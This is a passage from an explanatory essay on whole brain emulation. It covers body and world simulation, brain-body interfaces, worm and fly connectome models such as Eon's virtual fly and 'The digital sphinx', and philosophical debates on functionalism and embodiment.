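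Simulating the body takes little computing only in comparison with simulating the brain in detail. If a model of average activity in groups of neurons, running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, turned out to be enough, a convincing body and world would need more than half as much computing as the brain.

Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that the body is not a major bottleneck, since early emulations need only an adequate body. Eth and colleagues list simulating a body and environment as one of four essential technologies, but they don't count it among their two most uncertain factors.

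### Connecting the brain to the body

A sceptic could accept all these figures and still object that they measure the wrong thing, because simulating an arm is easy compared with finding out which nerve fibre controls which part of it, how hard the muscle pulls for each spike, and what information the sensory fibres carry back.

Each optic nerve has about a million fibres. Each fibre carries signals about one small patch of the scene, and two neighbouring fibres can signal different things about the same patch, such as brightening and dimming. If a scan stops where the nerve leaves the brain, modellers must connect about a million cut fibres to each virtual eye. They would have some guidance, because the brain lays out many of its inputs and outputs as maps, with neighbouring points in the world or on the body next to each other. Zanichelli and colleagues think these maps offer a plausible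 way to connect an emulation to new senses and limbs.

The strength of each connection is harder to find. *The embodied brain* (Wang-Chen and Ramdya, 2026), a review of models that join a simulated nervous system to a simulated body, reports that modellers often leave properties such as muscle force as free parameters because they are hard to measure. The simulated bodies also tend to lack detailed muscles and sense organs, and the fluid around a swimming or flying animal remains hard to simulate.

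Free parameters can hide mistakes. Suppose an emulated man reaches for a cup and his hand stops short. The brain model may be sending too weak a command, or the simulated muscle may be responding too weakly to a correct one. If the command is too weak, researchers could strengthen the muscle until the hand reaches the cup, but the brain model would still be wrong. The result would not count as emulation under the formal definition. One remedy Sandberg and Bostrom suggest is to record the normal traffic in living people's nerves and spinal cords, then check the body model against it separately.

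If the emulation can learn, it could correct many of these errors itself. People with cochlear implants learn to understand speech from a signal much cruder than the one a healthy ear sends. An emulation with fixed synapses would be simpler to model, but it couldn't adapt like this, so its makers would have to get every connection to the body nearly right at the start.

Chemistry poses a similar problem. Simulating it takes little computing, because the body contains only about 2,000 to 2,500 relevant small molecules and their levels mostly change over seconds or longer. Researchers can also map which neurons have receptors for a hormone. The headache, according to Sandberg, is working out what affects the hormone's production. In the near miss with a car, the brain triggers the release of adrenaline, which raises glucose, which changes what the brain remembers. A model has to get the size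 and timing of each step right, because any error feeds back into the brain. Gut microbes may also affect mood, in ways scientists don't yet understand well. Hanson thought early emulations would probably go mad if they got details such as the hormonal regulation of emotions wrong, even if the rest of the brain model was good.

The objection is sound, but the problem is a smaller version of one that emulation faces anyway. A project that can infer the properties of 170 trillion synapses should be able to handle several million nerve fibres and a few thousand chemicals. The interface will probably take a lot of tedious measurement, but it seems unlikely to delay the first human emulation.

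Brain-centredness therefore looks plausible, provided that "some parts of the body" includes the spinal cord, the retinas, a model of blood chemistry and limbs with realistic mechanics. Sandberg expects that an emulation could leave out the spleen and the growth of fingernails, and that the body will need far less detail than the brain. Researchers could test brain-centredness much as they would test scale separation, by giving the same emulated animal increasingly detailed bodies until its behaviour stopped changing. If the behaviour kept changing until they had modelled every organ, the assumption would be false.

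### A virtual world that keeps pace

A virtual body and world have to run at the same speed as the brain. If the brain runs ten times faster, the world must produce ten times as many images and sounds each second. Both therefore need computing power in proportion to their speed, and the world's share of the total stays the same whether the brain runs faster or slower than a biological one. Grace (2015) notes in *Time flies when robots rule the earth* that the memory a mind needs hardly depends on its speed. The same should apply to its surroundings, since a room contains as many objects at any speed.

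If an emulation ran at a thousand times human speed, a sense of touch that needs a thousand updates per second of experience would need a million per second of clock time. The brain model's own steps would be ten times shorter than the interval between those updates, so a machine that could run the brain at that speed could probably run the body too. Faults would be more urgent, though. If the senses failed, the emulation would experience three days of deprivation in about four minutes, possibly before anyone outside noticed.

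Emulations that share a virtual room also have to exchange signals quickly enough that nobody notices a delay. In his talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (Hanson, 2012), Hanson gives limits on how far apart their computers can be. His figures fit a simple rule, in which a signal travelling at the speed of light must make the round trip within a human reaction time of a tenth of a second, divided by the speed-up N:

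distance = (speed of light × 0.1 seconds) / 2N

At human speed, people can meet comfortably up to 15,000 kilometres apart, which covers most parts of the world. At a thousand times human speed, the limit is 15 kilometres.

### Smaller bodies for faster minds

A faster computer can speed up an emulated mind but not its physical body. Someone whose mind ran 16 times faster than normal, in a robot of ordinary size, would decide to raise an arm and then wait for what felt like many seconds while it rose. Hanson's solution is to shrink the body. He observes that the fastest human reactions take about a tenth of a second, and that no part of the human body moves back and forth much more than ten times a second. To keep reaction time and body movement matched, a mind that runs 16 times faster needs a body 16 times shorter.

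Basic mechanics supports the proportion. A muscle's force depends on its cross-section, which shrinks with the square of the body's length L, while the mass it has to move shrinks with the cube. A smaller limb therefore accelerates faster, in proportion to 1/L. Because it also has less distance to cover, the time for a complete movement is proportional to L. A limb one sixteenth as long can make the same gesture in a sixteenth of the time.

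The table applies both rules to the speeds that Hanson discusses, starting from a person 1.8 metres tall.

| Speed-up | Matching height | Clock time for one subjective year | Farthest comfortable virtual meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 11 centimetres | 23 days | about 1,000 kilometres |
| 256 | 7 millimetres | 34 hours | 60 kilometres |
| 1,000 | 1.8 millimetres | 9 hours | 15 kilometres |
| 16 million | 0.1 micrometres | 2 seconds | 1 metre |

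The last height is smaller than almost any bacterium, so a mind that fast could only have a virtual body or one badly matched to its speed.

Hanson (2016) notes in *The Age of Em* that gravity would seem weaker and wind stronger to someone in a body about a millimetre tall. By the same scaling, gravity would seem weaker in direct proportion to the speed-up. If someone running 260 times faster than a human knocked a cup off a table that matched their body size, the cup would seem to take about seven seconds to reach the floor.

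The brain might also have to fit inside the body. In 1994 Hanson calculated that a person 7 millimetres tall could carry a brain running about 260 times faster than a human one. It would use about 16 watts and glow "like Tinkerbell". He assumed molecular-scale mechanical computers, which don't exist, and a brain model that needs 10¹⁵ instructions per second to run in real time. The five-compartment model with learning needs about 600 times as many. Skull volume shrinks with the cube of the speed-up, while the computation needed per second grows in proportion to the speed-up, so the achievable speed falls with the fourth root of the computation needed for real time. If processors filled the skull in Hanson's design, the more demanding model would run about five times slower. The person would then be roughly 3.5 centimetres tall and about 50 times faster than a human.

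Hanson also describes keeping the brain in a data centre and having it control a distant body by radio or cable. The computer then no longer has to fit inside the skull, but the meeting distances in the table apply to the link between brain and body.

An emulation would be more comfortable in a body that matches its speed, but it doesn't need one. Small animals live with reflexes that are slow for their size, and if *Not so fast* is right about how they manage, good mechanical design can make up for some of the mismatch. People also learn to control machines that respond slowly, such as supertankers, and Hanson gives steering one as an example of a job for a slow mind.

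### Waiting for the outside world

Present chips would run a human emulation at close to human speed, but suppose engineers eventually reach a thousand times human speed. If the emulated person asks someone outside a question and the answer takes a minute, the wait feels like almost 17 hours. Waiting a month for laboratory neurons to mature feels like more than 80 years. The emulation could avoid the boredom by pausing or slowing down, but the answer wouldn't arrive any sooner.

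At this speed, Anna's emulation could finish her three-year thesis in 26 hours if the thesis is in pure mathematics and she needs nobody's help. Ten one-hour meetings with a human supervisor would add ten hours, or over a year of her own time. If she also needs one experiment that takes a month, the thesis will take more than a month however fast she thinks.

For any job, let p be the share of the original time that goes on waiting for the outside world. At a speed-up of N, the job takes

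p + (1 − p)/N

of the time it took before. If a tenth of a 100-hour job is waiting, an emulation at ten times human speed finishes in 19 hours and one at a thousand times human speed finishes in just over ten. The extra speed takes a hundred times the computing power while the emulation is thinking, and doesn't quite halve the time.

This limit least affects writing, mathematics, design and discussion among emulations that run at the same speed. It affects programming more. Hanson expects programmers to be among the fast emulations, but ordinary computers don't speed up along with them. A one-second test would seem to take about 17 minutes to an emulation running at a thousand times human speed, which would discourage trial and error.

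Fast emulations would spend the most time waiting in jobs that involve people, transport or laboratory work. Hanson guesses that about 80% of emulations' work would be office work in virtual reality and 20% physical, but office work can involve a lot of waiting too. In his 1994 essay, he expected most of the first emulations' colleagues to be ordinary humans, and most of the physical processes they managed to run at a pace that suits humans, so hardware that ran emulations much faster might not be worth its cost. He thought this would change as emulations formed communities that all ran at the same high speed. Members of such a community could hold meetings at any pace they liked, but they would still have to wait a month for neurons grown in a laboratory to mature.

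## What worm and fly models with simulated bodies show

Researchers have joined brain models to simulated bodies for a few small animals, mainly the worm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. Videos of these closed-loop tests can look convincing but are hard to interpret, because a body can move in a lifelike way for reasons that have little to do with its brain model.

The body runs in a physics engine, a program that calculates how jointed parts move when forces act on them. Each cycle of the loop has four steps:

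1. The engine works out the body's position and what it is touching, seeing or smelling.
2. The program converts these sensations into activity in chosen sensory neurons.
3. The brain model runs for a few milliseconds.
4. The program converts the activity of chosen output neurons into forces on the joints or muscles, and the engine moves the body.

Steps 2 and 4 form the interface between brain and body. Modellers fill gaps in knowledge of this interface with handwritten rules or a trained artificial neural network. They often train the network by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries out movements and a program adjusts it to earn a higher score. If the score depends on how closely the movements match those of filmed animals, the method is also called imitation learning.

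A network can learn to produce the right movements even from very unsuitable inputs. So when judging a model, it helps to know which parts came from measurements of the animal and which were trained or written to make the simulated body move.

### A worm that zigzags towards food

BAAIWorm, a 2024 model from Lei Ma's group in China, has a body with 96 muscles and finds food by zigzagging through a simulated fluid towards higher food concentrations. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that in OpenWorm, the earlier community project, the neurons could drive a body but received no sensory feedback, so adding that feedback was a real advance.

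The neurons are very detailed, with compartments less than 2 micrometres long and 14 types of ion channel. The team checked five of the neurons against electrical recordings from real cells and set the rest by grouping neurons with similar functions. The group's institute, the National Biomedical Imaging Center, says in *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans* that the model covers all 302 neurons, but Zanichelli and colleagues count only 136, less than half of the worm's nervous system.

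A program adjusted the strengths of the connections until the model's activity resembled recordings from worms. It didn't strictly require each synapse to match the real one's neurotransmitter. After this fitting, the correlations between the model's neurons typically differed from the recorded ones by about 0.28, on a scale from −1 to 1. Because the fitting aimed at this kind of match, the figure is weak evidence that the model could predict anything new. The model can follow food, but its connections stay fixed while it runs, so it can't learn to associate a new smell with food, which real worms can do.

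Removing the model's synapses or gap junctions disrupted its activity and impaired its forward movement. So the model depends on its connections, but almost any working network would fail this way. A better test of whether the connections are right would be to silence the same neuron in the model and in a living worm, then compare the effects.

### Realistic movement without a connectome

The most lifelike virtual fly does not simulate any of a fly's neurons. *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion* (Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz and colleagues, 2025) describes its body, which researchers at the Janelia Research Campus, Google DeepMind and elsewhere built from microscope images of a female fly. The body has 67 parts and can move in 102 independent ways. One ordinary artificial neural network controls walking and another controls flight. Each receives a steering command that specifies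 how the body's position and orientation should change next.

The simulated fly learned to fly and walk through imitation learning. The flight network trained on 216 filmed flights, totalling 43 seconds, by a larger species than the one the simulated body is modelled on. On 56 new flights, the simulated fly typically stayed within a quarter of a millimetre of the real fly's path. The walking network trained on about an hour of film. Like a real fly, the simulated one kept at least three feet on the ground, and more when it walked slowly. It also learned to make its feet stick at the right moments, although the training score didn't directly reward this.

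The model differed from real flies in some small ways. During manoeuvres, a real fly can change its wingbeat frequency by up to 40 beats a second, while the model's changed by 10 at most. But nobody could tell from a video of the model walking that it had no fly brain. Vaxenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the model lacks one and leave the connectome to future work.

*Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) uses the fly brain's wiring as the layout of a controller, then trains the controller. The simulated fly can walk, but it's unclear how much the wiring contributes, since training might have produced walking with a different layout too.

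### Eon's fly

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly. Its video shows a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean dust from its antennae, then walking on and starting to eat. Futurism quotes Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross as writing that the video shows "a copy of a biological brain" making a body move, rather than "a reinforcement learning policy mimicking biology".

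Two days after the announcement, Eon Systems published a much more careful technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The brain is the leaky integrate-and-fire model by Shiu and colleagues described earlier, with Lappalainen and colleagues' model of the visual system attached. The body is NeuroMechFly, which researchers in Lausanne, Switzerland, built from an X-ray scan of a fly and later gave simulated vision and smell. The brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. A fruit fly beats its wings about three times in that interval, and Eon acknowledges that the exchange may be too slow for some behaviours.

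A real fly's brain controls its body through more than 1,000 descending neurons, which run to the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. The nerve cord contains the circuits that coordinate the legs. Eon's model has no nerve cord and uses only a handful of the brain's outputs:

| What the virtual fly does | Neurons that control it |
|---|---|
| Turns | DNa01 and DNa02 |
| Walks forward | oDN1 |
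| Cleans its antennae | Antennal descending neurons such as aDN1 |
| Feeds | Proboscis motor neurons, mainly MN9 |

These neurons send commands to existing controllers trained to imitate the movements of real flies. Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly each neuron affects the body, for example how sharply the fly turns at a given firing rate. Wissner-Gross's statement is therefore fair about the brain model, which nobody trained to walk, but misleading about the legs.

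Eon compares its method to predicting where a car will go from the steering wheel and pedals, without simulating the engine. This is reasonable if the aim is to study how the brain steers, but the realistic leg movements in the video come from the "engine", so they provide no evidence about the brain.

Other parts of the brain model hardly affect what the fly does. Eon calls the visual system's activity somewhat "decorative" for this reason. The fly can't learn, and it has no internal state, such as hunger, that would change how it responds to the same food.

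Futurism reported that the model predicted the simulated fly's motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. The figure seems to come from Shiu and colleagues' proboscis test. The model had no body in that test, and guessing "no" every time would have scored 87%. Nobody has published a comparable figure for how well Eon's virtual fly matches a real one.

The body added less evidence than the video suggests, because the brain model could already produce the signals for grooming and feeding without a body. The new element was a loop in which several behaviours followed one another as the fly's surroundings changed. The Decoder reported in March that Eon had not released the interface between brain and body, so outsiders couldn't check how much that interface contributed.

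In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at Janelia who worked on the trained fly, said any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in this way might produce a walking fly. Philip Shiu, who led the work on the original brain model and is now Eon's head of engineering, partly agreed. He called it "not a full blown copy of a fly" and said he might prefer the term "digital twin" or "embodied model".

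### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, a group at the University of Washington posted a demonstration of the problem, in which they made a virtual fly walk with a worm's connectome. The journal eLife published it that August as *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe, Hu and Tuthill, 2026).

The virtual fly's senses feed into a model of the worm's 302 neurons, whose connections stay fixed. An artificial neural network converts the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. Reinforcement learning adjusted the interface between the neurons and the fly's body until its movements matched those of real walking flies. The combination walks realistically, even though the worm's neurons evolved to bend a legless body that crawls.

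An observation supports a hypothesis only to the extent that the observation is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. If a trained interface can make the body walk about as well with a worm's wiring as with a fly's, then walking is almost no evidence that the model connecting the senses to the legs resembles a fly's brain.

This objection applies fully to the walking in Eon's video. It applies less to the fly's decisions about when to groom or eat, because Eon didn't train a new interface to produce them and they depend on circuits for which researchers had checked the model's predictions in real flies. The hand-chosen settings could still have helped, and only a comparison with scrambled wiring would show how much.

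*The digital sphinx* lacks that comparison too. It suggests that a randomly connected network would do as well as the worm's, since all the learning happens in the interface, but doesn't test this. One of eLife's three reviewers asked for that test, and for others using a shuffled worm connectome and other simple systems in place of the worm. The same reviewer agreed with the paper's message but wanted it to cover any trained model with many adjustable parameters, including published work by academic groups.

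The other two reviewers questioned whether the worm's wiring is irrelevant to walking. Worms crawl by bending rhythmically, and walking is also rhythmic, so training may have adapted a rhythm already in the worm's circuits to move legs. One reviewer suspected that a worm's wiring would be harder to train for behaviours such as navigating by sight. The same reviewer asked how the team would have recognised a meaningless model if they had used a fly's brain with sensible connections and hadn't known from the start that the model was wrong. The paper doesn't answer this question, which is probably the most important one for anyone testing an emulation.

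### Flies that play video games

Janelia's male fly connectome, a newer map, fills one of the gaps in Eon's model. It covers the whole central nervous system of one animal, with about 166,000 neurons, about 33,000 of them in the nerve cord. Modellers can use it to follow the wiring from the brain to the neurons that move the legs.

In September 2026, after the virtual fly brain's release, hobbyists posted videos of it playing the shooting game Doom, working in Minecraft, controlling a robot and playing Beat Saber, a game where players slice blocks in time to music. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault looked for the code behind these projects and concluded, in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), that most of those he could check don't contain a full loop from sensing to movement.

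The Beat Saber player had trained heavily on a single song and couldn't play others. Its creator said it made little use of what it saw. Some other projects put a very flexible trained network on top of the connectome or used training to change the connectome model itself. In those cases, Mineault writes, "the connectome is beside the point". He likes the public interest and thinks some real science may come of it, but says that a full loop through an intact connectome is still a research problem.

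### Comparing real wiring with scrambled wiring

Two studies from autumn 2026 made the kind of comparison that the sphinx's reviewer wanted, with no trained interface. Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, modelled the leg circuits of two male flies, with about 10,000 neurons each. They stimulated two neurons that start forward walking and measured the activity of the motor neurons for opposing muscles, which straighten and bend the same joint. Their score for coordination is

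S = average of −ρ(e, f) over 20 pairs of opposing muscle groups,

where ρ is the correlation between the activity e of the neurons that straighten the joint and the activity f of those that bend it. A pair counts as zero if either side is barely active. S is 1 if the opposing muscles alternate perfectly and negative if they pull at the same time.

Guan and colleagues compared each fly's network with 30 scrambled versions and tuned three overall settings separately for every network, which keeps the comparison fair. Many scrambled networks were at least as rhythmic as the real ones. So the worm's wiring may well have given the sphinx a rhythm, as the reviewers suggested, but a random network could probably have done the same.

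The real networks did better on coordination, however, scoring 0.31 and 0.17, while the best scrambled versions scored 0.14 and 0.08. In the real wiring, neurons that excite one muscle tend to inhibit the opposing muscle through other cells, an arrangement the physiologist Charles Sherrington described more than a century ago. None of the scrambled networks had this arrangement. When Guan and colleagues swapped inputs between opposing muscles in the real networks, the muscles began to pull together instead of alternating. When they swapped inputs within the same muscle group, the networks kept at least 81% of their original score.

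These models had no body and received no sensations. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) gave a model a simulated body, so that its movements changed what it sensed. The model used a connectome of a female fly's brain and nerve cord, with 172,433 neurons, and kept the parameters of Shiu and colleagues' brain model. Two fixed rules connected it to the NeuroMechFly body. One set the firing of sensory neurons based on smells and approaching objects, and the other turned the firing of leg motor neurons into steps. Twenty virtual flies, which differed only in their random inputs and starting conditions, searched for 32 odour sources behind walls in nine arenas.

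| What controlled the fly | Share of odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| Real wiring | 95% |
| Scrambled wiring, with each neuron's number of connections unchanged | 18% |
| Real wiring without the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning smells | 11% |
| A random walk at the same speed | 7% |
| Leg commands from the real wiring, replayed with the senses off | 2% |

This is the best evidence so far that a connectome can guide a simulated body without training. The senses matter as much as the wiring, because the same leg commands were useless once the fly couldn't respond to what it smelled.

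The experiment doesn't test whether the nerve cord can coordinate walking, because the rule for the legs always produces forward steps. The rule also bases turning partly on the mushroom body's output neurons, which in real flies signal whether a smell is attractive. This suits the real wiring, and scrambled wiring might do better with a rule designed for it. Stimulating DNa02 on one side of a real fly turns it towards that side, but in the model the stronger leg activity on that side turns the body away.

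Minnick and colleagues also ran tests outside the simulated body on 15 pathways with known functions, setting the criteria for success in advance. Seven passed fully. Signals generally got through when a pathway supplied at least about 2% of its target's input. One important failure was the fly's emergency take-off, in which a cell called the giant fibre triggers a jump. In real flies, it does this largely through gap junctions, which the map doesn't include. The pathway worked once the team added them by hand.

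The model can learn, unlike Eon's fly. When dopamine accompanied a smell, a learning rule weakened the synapses that had made the smell attractive, and the simulated fly began to avoid it. But a smell activated 68% of the cells that should tell smells apart, compared with 5% to 10% in a living fly. As a result, training on one smell weakened the response to others just as much. The learning became specific to one smell only after the team cut one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength.

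### What a convincing test would need

Zanichelli and colleagues say that the field has no standard way to evaluate emulations, and that tests should include behaviour in a body and responses to controlled disturbances. Judging by the models above, such a test should have no trained interface. If one is unavoidable, researchers should give scrambled networks and another species' connectome the same training. In either case, they should record their predictions before they see the results, as Minnick and colleagues did.

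Predicting the effects of silencing neurons would be harder to fake than walking. Suitable data already exist for fly courtship. Cowley and colleagues silenced 23 types of visual neuron, one type at a time, and recorded how males moved and sang in 459 pairs of flies. They used the data to train an artificial network, but someone with a connectome model could silence the same cells in the model and check whether its behaviour changed in the same way. The test would be fair only if none of the data had been used to build the model or its interface.

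Even a model that passed might reproduce only behavior that flies share. Genetically identical flies differ in lasting habits, such as a tendency to turn left or right. To test whether a model copied an individual, researchers could measure a fly's habits, scan its brain, and check whether the emulation has the same habits.

The strongest test would be whether an emulation remembers what its fly learned. Researchers could train ten flies, each to avoid one of two smells chosen by a coin toss, then scan them and run the emulations without further training. The probability that all ten emulations would avoid the same smell as their own fly by chance is 1 in 1,024. The interface couldn't explain such a result, because it would be identical for all ten.

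Current fly models can't be expected to pass this test, because they calculate a connection's strength mainly from its number of synapses. A fly may store the memory by weakening synapses without losing any, in which case trained and untrained connections would look the same in the model. Researchers would need at least ten scans that show how strong each synapse is. The first complete map of a fly's brain took 33 person-years to proofread.

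## Whether a mind can exist apart from a living body

Suppose an emulation of Anna's brain talks, learns and remembers as she does, and passes every behavioural test. Philosophers disagree about whether it would experience anything. Some scientists also doubt that an emulation could ever pass such tests. Only the scientists' doubt affects forecasts of when emulation could arrive, because a lack of experience wouldn't delay an emulation that behaves correctly.

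### Functionalism and the replacement of neurons

Most of the case for emulated minds rests on functionalism, the view that a state is mental because of what it does, not what it is made of. On this view, pain is any state that results from injury and makes a creature wince, worry and want it to stop.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave an exact version in 1967, which Kleiner restates in *Defining Biological Naturalism*. It defines pain without referring to neurons. On this definition, every creature that can feel pain has a certain kind of organisation, which Putnam described as an abstract machine with inputs, states and probabilities of moving from one state to another. No such creature divides into parts that each have this kind of organisation. The creature is in pain when, and only when, some of its inputs belong to a particular set.

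Computational functionalism adds that the right organisation is a computation, so running the right program is enough for a mind. Seth (2025) points out in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that someone can accept functionalism without this addition, because some functions need a particular material, as digestion needs food. About a third of respondents to a 2020 survey of philosophers accepted any kind of functionalism, according to the blog post *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*.

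The philosopher Ned Block objected that the population of China could, with enough organisation, imitate a brain's neurons, and that it would be bizarre if a group mind resulted. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, replies that it seems just as bizarre for a mass of neurons to produce a mind, yet it does. To get past this clash of intuitions, he argues that any system with the same fine-grained organisation as a conscious one has the same experiences. "Fine-grained" means detailed enough to settle how the system would behave in any situation. He assumes the opposite and tries to derive something absurd:

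1. Suppose a silicon copy of someone's brain has the same organisation but no experience.
2. Surgeons could turn the person into the copy by replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did.
3. The organisation stays the same throughout, so the behaviour does too.
4. Somewhere along the way, experience must either stop suddenly or fade.
5. If it stops suddenly, swapping one neuron can switch a whole field of experience on and off. No known law of nature contains a jump like that.
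6. If it fades, someone halfway through sees pale pink while sincerely insisting that it is bright red. This person is rational and attentive, but wrong about nearly everything they feel.
7. Both outcomes are very implausible, so the silicon copy probably has experiences.

This leaves open whether the copy's experiences are the same as the person's. Suppose the person sees an apple as red and the copy sees it as blue. If surgeons replace the brain a tenth at a time, at least one step must change the colour noticeably, because ten unnoticeable changes can't turn red into blue. The surgeons could keep the original of that tenth, install its replacement as a spare circuit, and add a switch between them. Flipping the switch would change the apple's colour for the person, yet the person would notice nothing, because the brain's functional organisation would be the same either way. Chalmers found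 this even harder to believe than fading, although he now thinks the fading argument is stronger, according to Mogensen (2025) in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*.

The argument needs another step to cover emulation, because the thought experiment gives each neuron its own chip, whereas in an emulation one chip simulates millions of them. Chalmers extends the argument by replacing the neurons with tiny people who follow rules. The people gradually take over one another's jobs, keeping written records of each neuron's state, until one person does everything. He argues that the records still affect one another in the same pattern as the neurons did, so the whole system should still have the experience, though this is much less intuitive than replacing a single neuron.

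### Replies to the replacement argument

In the philosopher John Searle's version of the operation, you go blind as silicon replaces more of your brain. You want to cry out, but you hear your own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers answers that your panic and your belief that you are blind would have to correspond to something happening in your brain. He argues that nothing there could correspond to these new thoughts, because the brain's organisation hasn't changed.

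Block objects that Chalmers's argument assumes what it sets out to prove. Chalmers calls the person halfway through the replacement healthy because their organisation is intact. But if experience depends on neurons, the person's ability to observe their own experience has failed badly, which would explain why they are wrong about it. Mogensen thinks this is a real gap, though he wouldn't be surprised if somebody closed it.

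Mogensen's own view implies neither fading nor sudden loss. He treats a vivid experience as a single pattern of activity across the whole brain, and supposes that it has to be *brain* activity, much as water has to be H₂O. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear that it is happening in a brain. On this view, there is no fact of the matter halfway through about whether the person has the original experience, but they definitely don't have a dimmer one.

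This reply works if consciousness can have borderline cases and experiences are brain-wide patterns, but both claims are disputed. It also gives no independent reason to think that silicon lacks experience, so someone who accepts the reply should probably be undecided about whether Anna's emulation has experiences.

### Simulated storms

Searle objected to the idea of computer minds in general because he thought that consciousness comes from the causal powers of brains, as wetness comes from water. A computer model of a storm reproduces the storm's pattern but doesn't make anything wet. If he was right, a model of a brain could be perfectly accurate without being conscious.

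A simulated storm makes nothing wet, but this doesn't show that a simulated brain would lack consciousness. A contributor to the discussion *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* points out that a simulated calculator really does add, and that an emulated Atari console really does let you play its games. Copying a computation produces another instance of it. The comparison with storms therefore assumes that consciousness is more like rain than like addition, which is the point in dispute.

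Seth argues, more carefully than Searle, that simulating something is guaranteed to produce the real thing only if computation is enough to produce it. He rejects the reply that simulated rain would feel wet to simulated people, because that reply assumes simulated people can feel. That seems right, but it shows only that an emulation isn't guaranteed to have experiences.

The objection is much weaker when applied to behaviour. A good enough simulation of someone talking or playing chess does talk or play chess. Anna's emulation could also hand someone a real cup of tea by controlling a robot.

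### What a vat would need

Philosophers often imagine a brain kept alive in a vat while a supercomputer sends its nerves the signals they would normally receive. This thought experiment makes it seem obvious that a brain is enough for a mind. Cosmelli and Thompson (2010), in *Embodiment or Envatment?*, ask what the vat would have to do.

To keep a brain alive, a vat would need a substitute for blood and a fluid to cushion the brain and carry away waste. It would have to adjust the blood flow to each part of the brain from moment to moment, because busier parts need more. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but accounts for 20% of its oxygen use. It also uses hormones to regulate its own supply of glucose. The brain would therefore regulate the vat, which would have to respond continuously.

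The vat would also have to supply sensations. When Anna looks round a room, the signals in every fibre of her optic nerve must change in step with her brain's commands to her eyes. Muscles would be hard to imitate too. In the sea slug *Aplysia*, the feeding muscles respond slowly, and their response depends on what they did earlier, so the nervous system only partly controls them. The researchers who modelled this system concluded that the body's computing ability can rival that of the nervous system controlling it. Cosmelli and Thompson find it hard to imagine a supercomputer imitating all this by stimulating nerve endings. They think the brain would need real sense organs and muscles that it could regulate.

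By this stage the vat is a body in all but name. Cosmelli and Thompson conclude that the brain and vat together would have to meet two requirements:

- Life-regulation: the system actively controls the flow of matter and energy through itself, and so maintains the conditions it needs.
- Sensorimotor agency: the system actively controls its own interactions with the outside world.

They call this a null hypothesis, to be assumed until someone shows otherwise. They also propose a more general hypothesis, that consciousness requires a whole living system and not just a brain. The case for a surrogate body is persuasive for a biological brain. The general hypothesis needs more support, because a brain could depend on a body without the body being part of the mind.

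### A cause of the mind or a part of it

Block had criticised earlier work of this kind for confusing what causes consciousness with what constitutes it. Nobody can think for long without lungs, but few people would say that thinking happens partly in the lungs. On the orthodox view, the body provides background conditions, and brain activity determines what a person experiences.

Cosmelli and Thompson reply that nobody has a clear way to make this distinction. People usually treat the part with the most important causal role as the part that constitutes experience. But in a system where everything affects everything else, it may be impossible to separate one part's role from the state of the whole.

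They also suggest a test, which is to imagine removing the body while keeping everything in the brain exactly the same. If experience would continue, the body was only a cause of it. They argue that the brain couldn't stay the same, because the processes that matter for consciousness can't happen without a body, and that this is a reason to count the body as part of what constitutes experience.

I don't think the test shows this. A fish can't live without water, but water isn't part of the fish. The test shows only dependence, which Block accepts. The point about drawing the line is better, although brain and body aren't equally closely linked at every timescale. Blood flow takes a few seconds to respond fully to a burst of neural activity, while what somebody sees can change in a fraction of a second. That suggests neurons mostly determine which experience a person has at a given moment.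 Cosmelli and Thompson themselves say it is difficult to tell whether the core of subjective experience is purely neural.

Rupert claims in *Embodiment, Consciousness, and Neurophenomenology* that close attention to the body makes no progress on the hard problem, the question of why any physical process comes with experience at all. If he's right, adding a body to an emulation can't by itself explain why the emulation would feel anything.

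### If a simulated body is enough

Much of the vat argument depends on the brain being made of living tissue, which dies within minutes without blood. An emulated brain has no such tissue, and although its computers need electricity and cooling, technicians provide those and the emulated person doesn't regulate them. The need for a two-way connection between brain and body still applies, so simulated neurons have to affect simulated hormones and muscles, which have to affect the neurons in turn.

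If a simulated body can provide that connection, Cosmelli and Thompson's argument leaves emulation possible but requires engineers to simulate a body as well as a brain. Simulating the body and its surroundings would take roughly a thousandth of the computing that the brain needs, so it would hardly change when emulation could arrive.

Whether Anna's body only causes her mental states or is part of them would still affect what counts as a copy of her. If it only causes them, her emulation could use any body that sends the right signals. But if it is part of them, her emulated mind includes the body model as well as the brain model. Putting her emulation into a generic body would then replace part of her mind, so a complete copy would also require a scan of her body.

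In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that a mind can extend beyond the body. They describe Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who looks up addresses in a notebook that he always carries and trusts. They count the notebook's contents among his beliefs because it does for him what memory does for other people. If they are right, and Anna relies on her phone in the same way, a scan of her brain would miss some of her beliefs, but copying the phone as well would solve this. Critics object, much as Block does, that being connected to a mind doesn't make something part of it. The argument is about beliefs, so it affects what Anna's emulation must include but not whether it feels anything.

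### If the body has to be alive

Thompson and Cosmelli (2011), in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, hold that the minimum biological requirements for consciousness include a living body. If the body has to be alive, no program can meet the requirement, because simulated glucose doesn't nourish anything. But the vat argument shows only that a living brain needs something that performs a body's functions. It doesn't show that an emulated brain, which isn't alive, needs a living body.

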